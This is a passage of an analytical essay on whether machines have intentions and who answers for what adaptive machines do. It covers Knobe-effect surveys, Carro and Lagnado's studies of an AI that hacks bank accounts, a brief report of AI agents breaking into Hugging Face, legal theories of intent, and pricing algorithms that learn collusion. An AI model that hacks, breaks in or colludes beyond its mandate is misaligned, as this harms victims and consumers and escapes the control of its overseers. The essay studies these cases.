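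Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, each of whom read one version. The difference was even larger, with 90.5% calling the effect intentional in the harm version and 7.5% in the help version.

Under the definition of intention that Ward and colleagues proposed, both the harm and the help are side effects, because the chairman would have just as much reason to adopt the plan if something else were going to cause them anyway. Most people agree with the definition about the help but not about the harm, so their judgements of intention must depend on something besides the chairman's reasons for adopting the plan.

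Philosophers disagree about why people answer this way. Knobe thinks that the ordinary concept of acting intentionally is partly moral. Others, including Fred Adams and Annie Steadman, think that respondents answer as they do because they make further assumptions about the chairman's attitudes. Another suggestion is that people call the harm intentional because they want to condemn him and the survey gives them no other way to do so. The German survey is some evidence against this suggestion. It first asked how much blame he deserved, so respondents had already had a chance to condemn him, and nine out of ten still called the harm intentional.

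Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether someone was a manager. They conclude that there is almost certainly no single true explanation. This conclusion may be premature, because one cause could affect some people more strongly than others.

If people judge cars as they judge the chairman, the woman in the merge example may think the car made her brake on purpose partly because she minded braking. If it had slowed her down just before a speed camera and saved her a fine, she might have thought it did so by accident.

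Whether people judge machines this way may depend on how the machines look. In *You Did That on Purpose!*, Kegel and Ghanem (2024) compared a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot built to closely resemble a person). They found the Knobe effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot, and concluded that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more humanlike. None of the existing explanations they tested could account for the effect in the android's case.

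An effect that is statistically significant for one robot but not for another doesn't by itself show that people judge the two differently, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a weaker effect. If the result holds up, people would call a side effect intentional when the robot with the more lifelike face caused it, but not when the other robot caused the same effect for the same reason. An automated car has no face, but at motorway speed the woman may assume that a person is driving it, and so judge it by whatever standard she applies to people.

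### Who chose the means

The studies so far mostly varied what kind of thing the agent was, what it knew or what happened. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (March 2026), Carro and Lagnado varied how much the machine decided for itself. They asked people in the UK and the US about an AI system that hacks bank accounts after dealing with a user. Participants rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100 on how far each caused the losses, could have foreseen them and was to blame, and on whether the losses would have happened without that party. The researchers didn't ask directly whether the AI intended the losses.

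In the first study, 50 people read that a user told an AI to make money and that the AI decided to do so by hacking. They rated the AI at 80.4 as a cause and the user at 42.2. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26% mentioned intent or foresight and 20% mentioned autonomy.

The second study compared three versions of the story, each with a different group of participants. In the *low-agency* version, the user told the AI to make money by hacking accounts. The *medium-agency* version was the same as in the first study. In the *high-agency* version, the AI also set the goal, having worked out that money would increase its influence in society. The average ratings were:

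| Version | AI as cause | User as cause | AI's foresight | User's foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency: user sets goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 51.9 | 81.0 |
| Medium agency: user sets goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| High agency: AI chooses both | 78.1 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 41.3 |

(Carro and Lagnado give slightly inconsistent group sizes. They report recruiting 159 people, but their three groups add up to 162.)

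In all three versions, the AI carries out the hack and the account holders lose money. Yet participants rated the AI as more of a cause, and as better able to foresee the losses, when it chose the means. Letting it also choose the goal did not significantly change its causal rating. Rehak argues that machines lack real agency because their goals come from outside. These participants don't seem to have shared his concern, at least when judging causes.

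The influencing car resembles the medium-agency AI because its engineers set the goal and its program chose the move. If the result carries over from hacking to driving, people who know how the car works should attribute the braking of the woman in the next lane more to the car than they would if an engineer had programmed that move. But she has to guess who decided what, while participants in the experiment knew this from the story.

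In the third study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. Participants rated the human as the greater cause, even when the AI had ordered the hack. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose to hack, the human scored about 92 and the AI less than 30. An AI that made the same choice had scored 79.5. Participants therefore judged a human to be more of a cause than an AI that made the same decision, which is hard to explain by effects alone.

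In two further studies, Carro and Lagnado added other parties to the story. When they mentioned the AI's developer, participants rated the user as less of a cause but rated the AI almost the same. They then divided the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. In the medium-agency version, the user's causal rating fell from 50.9 to 25.0, though the user's actions were the same as before.

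This is a practical example of Abel and colleagues' point about boundaries. We can describe an automated car as one machine, or as a planning program that gives instructions to a steering system. If people respond as they did to the hacking stories, the second description could lower their estimate of what the passenger contributed. Even an accurate company description of a product may therefore affect how people distribute causal responsibility.

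### Effects that don't match attributions

People may condemn what a machine did without thinking it acted intentionally. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) give a reason to think so in *How Humans Judge Machines*. They presented dozens of scenarios to 5,904 people in the United States, with 150 to 200 in each experimental condition. Some participants read that a person had performed an action, and others read that a machine had.

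Statistical models of the answers suggested that people judge machines mainly by how much harm they see, but judge humans by the combination of harm and intention. Participants also tended to attribute either a lot of intention or very little to a human, while their ratings for machines varied less. As a result, they excused humans more readily than machines for accidents, but excused machines more readily when an action looked deliberate.

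Anger at a machine is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks it meant to do harm. A cyclist might condemn an automated car for knocking her down without having any view of its intentions. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and people may react differently when they are hurt themselves.

A machine's effect on a group can also depend on behaviour that has no aim. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis showed this in 2017 in an online game with 4,000 people in 230 networks. Each network had 20 positions, and the players had to choose colours so that no two neighbours matched. Players could see only their immediate neighbours, so a group could get stuck when everyone made the choice that looked best locally.

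In some networks, Shirado and Christakis gave three of the 20 positions to bots, simple programs that sometimes picked a colour at random, and the rest to humans. When the bots held central positions and picked randomly only occasionally, the median time to solve the puzzle fell by 55.6%. The bots also changed how the humans played with one another, so the benefits spread beyond the bots' immediate neighbours.

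By Soltanzadeh's standard, such a bot would have considerable agency, at least if agency depends on influence rather than perception. But the bot helped by choosing colours at random, and a random choice isn't aimed at anything. Shirado and Christakis intended the bots to affect coordination, so the intention again belonged to the people behind the machine. The time a group takes to finish also doesn't show whether the players thought of the bots as agents. Similarly, the drivers who learned to get past Sagheb and colleagues' automated car could adapt to it without deciding what it intended.

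### Anthropomorphism as an objection

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities to things that aren't human. Critics of machine intention often argue that when people see purposes in a robot, we learn about the people and not the robot. One source of support is that people also see purposes in moving triangles. Another is ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. Users credited it with understanding and empathy, though it relied on fairly superficial tricks with language.

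Fluent language makes people more likely to attribute intentions to machines. Until recently, almost anything that could hold a varied conversation was a person, so we are used to treating fluent sentences as signs of a mind. Freire and colleagues call the resulting impression *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They point out that ordinary grammar encourages it too, because a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" treats the program as a speaker.

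The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reply that current language models differ from ELIZA because the impression of a real speaker soon disappears when someone keeps talking to ELIZA, but survives with a language model. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate over long conversations, and that even a perfectly consistent model might only produce a more persistent illusion.

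Their second answer is better, but it doesn't show that the impression is an illusion. The same tendency that makes us see intentions in triangles makes us see them in other people, and we are usually right about people. Freire and colleagues accept that some psychological descriptions of machines may be correct, and want researchers to examine each claimed capacity separately.

We can state more exactly what would make an attribution good evidence. Let *A* be the event that observers attribute an intention to something, and *I* the hypothesis that it has one. Whether *A* supports *I* depends on this ratio:

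*P*(*A* | *I*) / *P*(*A* | not *I*)

If observers attribute intentions to nearly everything that moves in a certain way, they are almost as likely to do so when a thing has no intentions as when it has them, and the attribution is almost worthless as evidence. It is informative only if observers withhold it from things without intentions. Heider and Simmel's students did badly by this standard. The people who judged a robot by its apparent effort did distinguish between cases, but we don't know whether they did so correctly. To estimate how much more likely observers are to attribute intentions to machines that have them than to machines that don't, we would need some machines that we already knew had intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether any do.

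Investigators can sometimes use better evidence than an observer's impression. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its August report on the incident, the evaluation organisation METR judged the agents' motives from records of their reasoning and messages rather than from the damage.

Dennett can accept most of the objection from anthropomorphism. On his view, whether the triangles or machines have beliefs depends on how well intentional descriptions predict their behaviour, not on whether people describe them that way. Most of the experiments on attribution asked people to rate or explain behaviour they had already seen or read about, so they don't show whether the attributions would have helped anyone predict what came next.

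Researchers could test this with the merging cars. They could tell one group of drivers that the car wants the space and expects them to yield, and tell another that it tends to cut in when a gap is a certain length. Both groups would then predict its moves, first in ordinary traffic and then among drivers who refuse to give way. If the car detected that drivers had stopped yielding and began to hold back, the first group should adjust its predictions sooner, because it was told why the car had been cutting in. If the second group predicted just as well, describing the car as wanting something would not have helped drivers predict its moves.

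## Who answers for what an adaptive machine changes

Suppose that during the merge the woman brakes in time, but the driver behind her doesn't and hits the back of her car. Someone will have to pay for the damage, and if anyone dies, a prosecutor may want to bring charges. The passenger in the automated car was reading, and its engineers never considered this particular gap. The company says the car made its own decision, the kind of excuse that critics of "agency washing" expect.

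If the car is an agent, or intended to make the woman brake, perhaps the car itself should answer for the crash. Biggs reaches a similar conclusion about robots that have learned enough from experience.

### The robot that comes of age

Biggs accepts that a court would probably blame the programmer for what a factory robot does, because the robot only carries out instructions. He thinks a social robot is different because it keeps learning after people start using it. It begins like a child, with strict instructions, and gradually develops decision-making methods that its programmer neither supplied nor anticipated. Biggs argues that we must then judge the robot responsible for its decisions, and that the programmer is "innocent, or at best merely an accomplice!"

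He supports this with the law on minors. Parents, whom he calls "societal programmers", answer for a child until the child reaches a certain age, and the child doesn't have to pass a test of judgement. Similarly, a robot that had worked among people for long enough and had learned to handle most of the common problems in its job might become accountable for what it does.

An accomplice shares the guilt, so calling the programmer an accomplice is very different from calling them innocent. It also requires Biggs to assume that the robot can commit a crime. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, points out that people can be guilty of assisting a crime only if someone else commits one, and that machines currently can't commit crimes.

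Criminal law does have a doctrine of *innocent agency*, but the innocent party is the intermediary. If a man sends poison by a courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel, the sender is guilty and the courier is not. The doctrine applies to people who meant to cause harm, though, and Biggs has in mind a programmer who didn't.

He excuses the programmer mainly because nobody could have anticipated the robot's decision. But he also says that we design intelligent robots precisely so that we don't have to anticipate every situation. A company that chooses to sell a machine because it can do things nobody planned can answer for that choice, even if the company couldn't have predicted the particular result.

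### What people gain at eighteen

Age is a workable test for people because most of them develop in similar ways, and age is much easier to check than good judgement. The law still sets different ages for different purposes. A court in England can convict a ten-year-old of a crime, years before she is old enough to vote.

According to *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), children in many cultures start to resist adults' requests that seem harmful or unfair to them from the age of three or four. Their moral development depends on learning to see a situation from several points of view, predict the effects of their actions, and ask for reasons. It also builds on social dispositions that humans evolved and that AI systems don't inherit.

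Chai and Railton think AI agents need an upbringing too, so they would probably accept part of Biggs's comparison. But their account depends on what the machine has learned, not how long it has been running. A robot could spend ten years in a hospital corridor and learn only that people get out of its way. If the hospital copied the robot's software into a new body, the copy would have ten years of experience and no time in service, so a test based on age wouldn't tell us how to treat it.

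When their daughter comes of age, parents lose the authority to make her decisions and, at about the same time, stop being responsible for them. A robot's owner loses no authority after ten years and can still retrain the robot, restrict it to one floor or switch it off. So even if we accept the comparison with minors, the owner's position is still like that of a minor's parent.

An adult also has things a court can take away, such as savings or liberty, but Biggs's robot has neither. Biggs acknowledges that we have no legal framework for holding machines responsible, yet he later writes that robots and humans "share the same societal and legal responsibility for their actions".

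### Moral factors and divided agency

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, wants to recognise what machines contribute without holding them responsible. He lists three marks of a moral agent:

- It can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong.
- Others expect it to meet moral standards.
- It is responsible for its actions and accountable for their consequences.

Brey thinks some machines may come to have the first two marks. The second is easy to meet, since people already expect machines not to produce unethical results, although this may be an expectation about their designers. He doubts that machines can have the third, because they lack free will and cannot feel pleasure or pain. List would dispute the point about free will, but the one about feeling is harder to answer, because blame and punishment affect people partly by being unpleasant. Brey suggests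 the term "quasi-moral agents" for machines that can explain their moral reasoning and respond to criticism.

He uses the term *moral factor* for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or how morally someone behaves. A speed bump and a pothole can both make people drive more safely by slowing them down. The speed bump is an intentional moral factor and the pothole an accidental one, but the intention belongs to the designers and traffic controllers. We can trace all the factors behind a result to see what to redesign and which people to hold responsible.

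Brey developed this view partly in response to Thomas Powers and Deborah Johnson, who had called even a speed bump an agent. On their account, what an artefact does combines its designer's intentions, its user's input and its own behaviour. They still placed moral responsibility on the people who put their intentions into the artefact, especially its designers.

Johnson later developed this division of agency with Mario Verdicchio. The user, the designer and the artefact bring about a result together, but only the humans contribute intentions, so only they can be responsible. One of their cases is the Volkswagen software that reduced diesel cars' emissions during official tests. Nobody thinks the software committed the fraud, even though the fraud depended on it.

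The philosopher Sven Nyholm attributes more agency to the machine. He argues that an automated car can pursue goals and adapt to its surroundings, but that people set those goals, supervise the car, and can stop or change it, so they remain responsible. This describes a company that monitors its cars and updates their software better than a passenger who is reading. On his view, we can agree with Biggs that the machine is an agent without agreeing that its makers are innocent.

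Adaptive machines don't fit neatly into Brey's division between intentional and accidental factors. The engineers wrote a score that rewards the car for relying on other drivers to yield, so its contribution seems less accidental than the pothole's. Yet no engineer intended this car to make this woman brake. We need a category for effects that people made likely without aiming at them, and criminal law has several.

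### Direct and oblique intent

Ashton surveys how courts, mainly in England and the United States, grade a person's state of mind. The names and details vary between countries, but the grades are roughly as follows:

| Kind of fault | What it requires | Example: a human driver cuts in and causes a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The result was the person's aim, or a means to it | He wants the other car to crash |
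| Oblique intent | The person knew that the result was virtually certain | He wants only the space, but knows that a crash is virtually certain |
| Recklessness | The person knowingly took an unjustified risk | He knows that he may cause a crash and cuts in anyway |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of the risk | He doesn't check his mirror |
| Strict liability | Causing the harm is enough | He answers for the crash however carefully he drove |

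A person can directly intend something without wanting it for its own sake. In a 1960 English case, a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, because that was his means of exposing the mayor. A person can also intend a result that is unlikely, as when an assassin tries to kill someone by firing from so far away that he expects to miss.

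The standard example of oblique intent is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. English courts can convict him of murder. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, proposed asking whether he knew the deaths would follow if his plan succeeded, so that he couldn't excuse himself by pointing out that the bomb was unreliable.

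Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, and under it the second driver, who was behind the woman, braked as a side effect. Making someone brake isn't a crime, but if it were, a court could still ask whether the car obliquely intended him to brake. The answer would depend on whether the car's program predicted that he was virtually certain to brake. A program that models only the woman makes no prediction about him, so it can't have oblique intent either.

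Courts sometimes treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it. Engineers who left the second driver out of the calculation so that nobody could say the car foresaw his braking might therefore be held responsible, but engineers who left him out to speed up the calculation probably wouldn't be.

### A definition of intent for algorithms

When a program doesn't learn, a court can consider what its programmer intended. Ashton describes a dispute that reached the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020. A cryptocurrency exchange called Quoine had lost access to its market data, and a trading program belonging to a firm called B2C2 sold at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set that price nine months earlier, in case the market had no data. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that they were a mistake. The court asked whether the programmer had known that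 people would accept such a price only by mistake. Quoine couldn't prove that he had, so its argument failed.

The court could reason this way because the program always did the same thing with the same input. If a program has learned its behaviour, its programmer's state of mind nine months earlier may tell us very little. Ashton therefore proposes a definition of intent that we can apply to the program itself. The program must first have some basic capacities, such as choosing between actions, predicting their results with a causal model of its own, and preferring some states of the world to others. It then directly intends a result by taking an action if these conditions hold:

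- *Free agency.* It could have acted differently.
- *Knowledge.* It can observe or infer the result.
- *Foreseeable causality.* By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- *Aim.* It aims at the result or, failing that, it had an alternative that it estimated was less likely to cause the result.

The second way of meeting the last condition is too broad. Suppose the influencing car's program does predict that the driver behind the woman will brake whenever she does. By waiting, the car would have made his braking less likely, so by Ashton's definition it directly intended him to brake, even though his braking didn't help it. By the same reasoning, the man with the bomb directly intended to kill the passengers, and very little would count as oblique intent.

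Ashton replies that courts already infer aims from actions. We don't need a confession from someone who points a loaded gun at a person's head and fires. That is true, but firing the gun has no other obvious purpose, while the car had an obvious reason to cross that didn't involve the second driver. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021), he uses the aircraft example to add a separate definition of oblique intent to earlier formal models. This seems a better way to deal with foreseen harm.

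The judge in an English murder trial told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head and see what he intended. Investigators have an advantage with machines because engineers can look inside a program for its predictions, although some trained programs make none explicitly.

Ashton worries that a program could learn to do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be criminally responsible. He doesn't want to put algorithms on trial, but if investigators could show that the program intended the harm, its owner would find it harder to claim ignorance. The machine's intention could therefore help to establish a person's responsibility, whereas Biggs took it as a reason to excuse a person.

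Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, similarly separate a machine's legal status from the question of whose conduct its actions count as. They propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's actions as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. Under this approach, a court could attribute intentional conduct to the company that runs the car without first deciding whether the car has a mind.

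### Risky agents without intentions

Some actions are offences only because of the intention behind them. Ashton gives the example of *spoofing*, in which a trader places orders that he intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Placing and cancelling orders are each legal. If a program does the same and programs can't have intentions, there may be no offence for anyone to answer for.

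Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to prevent people from escaping liability this way. They think current AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and they propose two remedies. Where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Courts should also hold the people who design, train and use the program to an *objective standard*, which compares their conduct with a reasonable person's.

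One model for assigning responsibility is the law on employers and other principals, who are liable for what their agents do on their behalf and for training or supervising them badly. Under this model, replacing a human agent with a program should not lower anyone's duty of care. For example, a firm that uses an AI system to manage clients' money should owe those clients the same high standard of care as a firm that uses human advisers.

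Ayres and Balkin apply this to a chatbot that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. That test makes no sense for a program without a state of mind. They would treat the chatbot as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers chose the training material carefully, tested it and filtered out harmful answers.

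They argue that the law usually considers a speaker's actual state of mind in order to protect human liberty. If people risked punishment for every honest mistake, they would be afraid to speak, whereas a program isn't afraid of anything. This is a good reason not to protect the program, but the people who pay the damages can be afraid. A small developer who can't predict what a court will consider reasonable might withdraw a useful chatbot.

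The presumption about foreseeable consequences is also cruder than the test courts use for people accused of murder. English courts tried something similar after a 1961 case and soon gave it up, because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. The presumption seems acceptable for deciding who should compensate the woman on the motorway, but not for sending an engineer to prison. A court's presumption that a program intended something is also no evidence that it did, since Ayres and Balkin recommend the presumption for programs they think have no intentions.

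The European Union's AI Act also does not rely on intention. Its definition of an AI system covers machines that operate with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This sounds much like Biggs's description of a social robot. The definition mentions explicit or implicit objectives but not intentions, and the Act places duties on the people and companies that provide or use the systems. The reactive and influencing cars would probably both count as AI systems, while the fixed car probably wouldn't, because it infers nothing.

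### Corporations run by machines

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that holding humans responsible is necessary but won't be enough. They compare relying on it alone to a legal system in which only a shop's owner can be liable when a worker goes on a murderous rampage. The owner may have hired carefully and been unable to predict the attack. The worker could have prevented it by not attacking anyone, so the law needs to give the worker a reason not to.

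Arbel and colleagues believe that AI agents already make decisions without human review, pursuing goals that no human fully chose. To influence those decisions, courts would have to penalise the right machine, which is difficult when a program can start copies of itself and then shut them down. They divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* links each action to a human who may have to answer for it. *Thick identity* picks out an AI agent with stable goals of its own, so that a penalty falls on the entity that has those goals.

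Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued, and it can act only by presenting a secure digital certificate that identifies it. The AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals. If the A-corp harms someone, it pays damages, which leaves it with less money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect this to make the AI systems careful, whether or not they are conscious or care about the law.

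This proposal gives the machine property to lose, which Biggs's robot lacked. Chai and Railton point out that we already fine corporations and break them up without supposing that a corporation has a single mind.

However, the penalty works only if the machine takes it into account. The influencing car's score doesn't include damages, so a fine wouldn't change its next merge unless someone, or some managing program, changed the score. In practice, the fine would influence whoever could do that. Arbel and colleagues' proposal is more convincing for the systems they write about, which are more capable and adjust to costs they discover for themselves.

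Victims might also go without compensation. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit the losses of an A-corp's owners to what they have invested. Suppose an A-corp with assets of $50,000 runs an automated taxi that causes $400,000 in injuries. Without insurance, the victims are $350,000 short unless a court can make the owners pay. Existing law sometimes allows this, and Arbel and colleagues think it would do so in many cases where a human could have prevented the harm. They are also open to removing the limit if it works badly.

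The legal scholar Shruti Rajagopalan raises a different difficulty in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has recognised non-human legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years. All of them acted through human officeholders who could be found, questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp has a human owner, but the manager who makes the decisions is a program. The owner can pay damages but may be unable to explain to a court why the program made a particular decision.

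### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing programs raise the same questions without a crash. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which programs repeatedly set prices and learned from the profits. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they could not communicate. If one cut its price, the others punished it with lower prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high prices. The same pattern appeared when costs or demand differed between sellers and when the number of sellers changed.

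Suppose two petrol stations each earn €100 a day at the competitive price and €150 a day if both charge a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns €200 that day.

| What a station does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price high | €150 | €150 | €150 | €150 | €600 |
| Undercuts; its rival responds with one day of low prices | €200 | €100 | €150 | €150 | €600 |
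| Undercuts; its rival responds with three days of low prices | €200 | €100 | €100 | €100 | €500 |

One day of punishment only cancels the gain from undercutting, but three days turn that gain into a loss of €100, so a program that has learned this will keep its price high. Drivers pay more for petrol, although nobody at one station has discussed prices with anybody at the other.

We can test whether such a program intends its rival to charge a high price by guaranteeing that high price. The program could then undercut the rival every day and earn €200 instead of €150, so its only reason to keep its own price high is that this keeps the rival's price high. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it therefore intends the rival's high price.

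But the programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated used *Q-learning*, in which a program learns how much each choice tends to earn in the long run without modelling what causes the earnings. Like the car that learned to cut into short gaps, a Q-learning program may respond to its rival without representing the rival as something that responds. Ashton argues that such programs still plan implicitly, because later rewards change how they value earlier choices.

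Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Stations didn't announce that they were using it, so the economists inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. We would expect this if the programs had learned to avoid competing, but we can't tell from margins what any program had learned, and the economists may have misjudged which stations used one.

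Even if investigators proved that both programs intended to keep prices high, the firms might not have broken the law. American and European competition law prohibits agreements and other coordination between firms. A firm may still set its prices in response to its rivals' prices, and high prices that result don't by themselves prove an agreement. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a pricing algorithm shared by several firms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing another firm into adopting the prices it recommends. Two firms whose separate programs each learned to punish price cuts would seem to have done neither.

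Before they published their simulations, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues warned in *Algorithmic Pricing* (2018) that authorities might have to reconsider their traditional tools against collusion. One option, suggested by the approach that Ayres and Balkin recommend, is a law requiring firms to take reasonable care that their programs don't learn to punish price cuts. A firm could check by showing its program a single price cut from a simulated rival. If the program lowered its own price for several days and then raised it again, the firm would know it had a problem. Legislators would have to create this duty, because failing to run a test isn't an agreement either.
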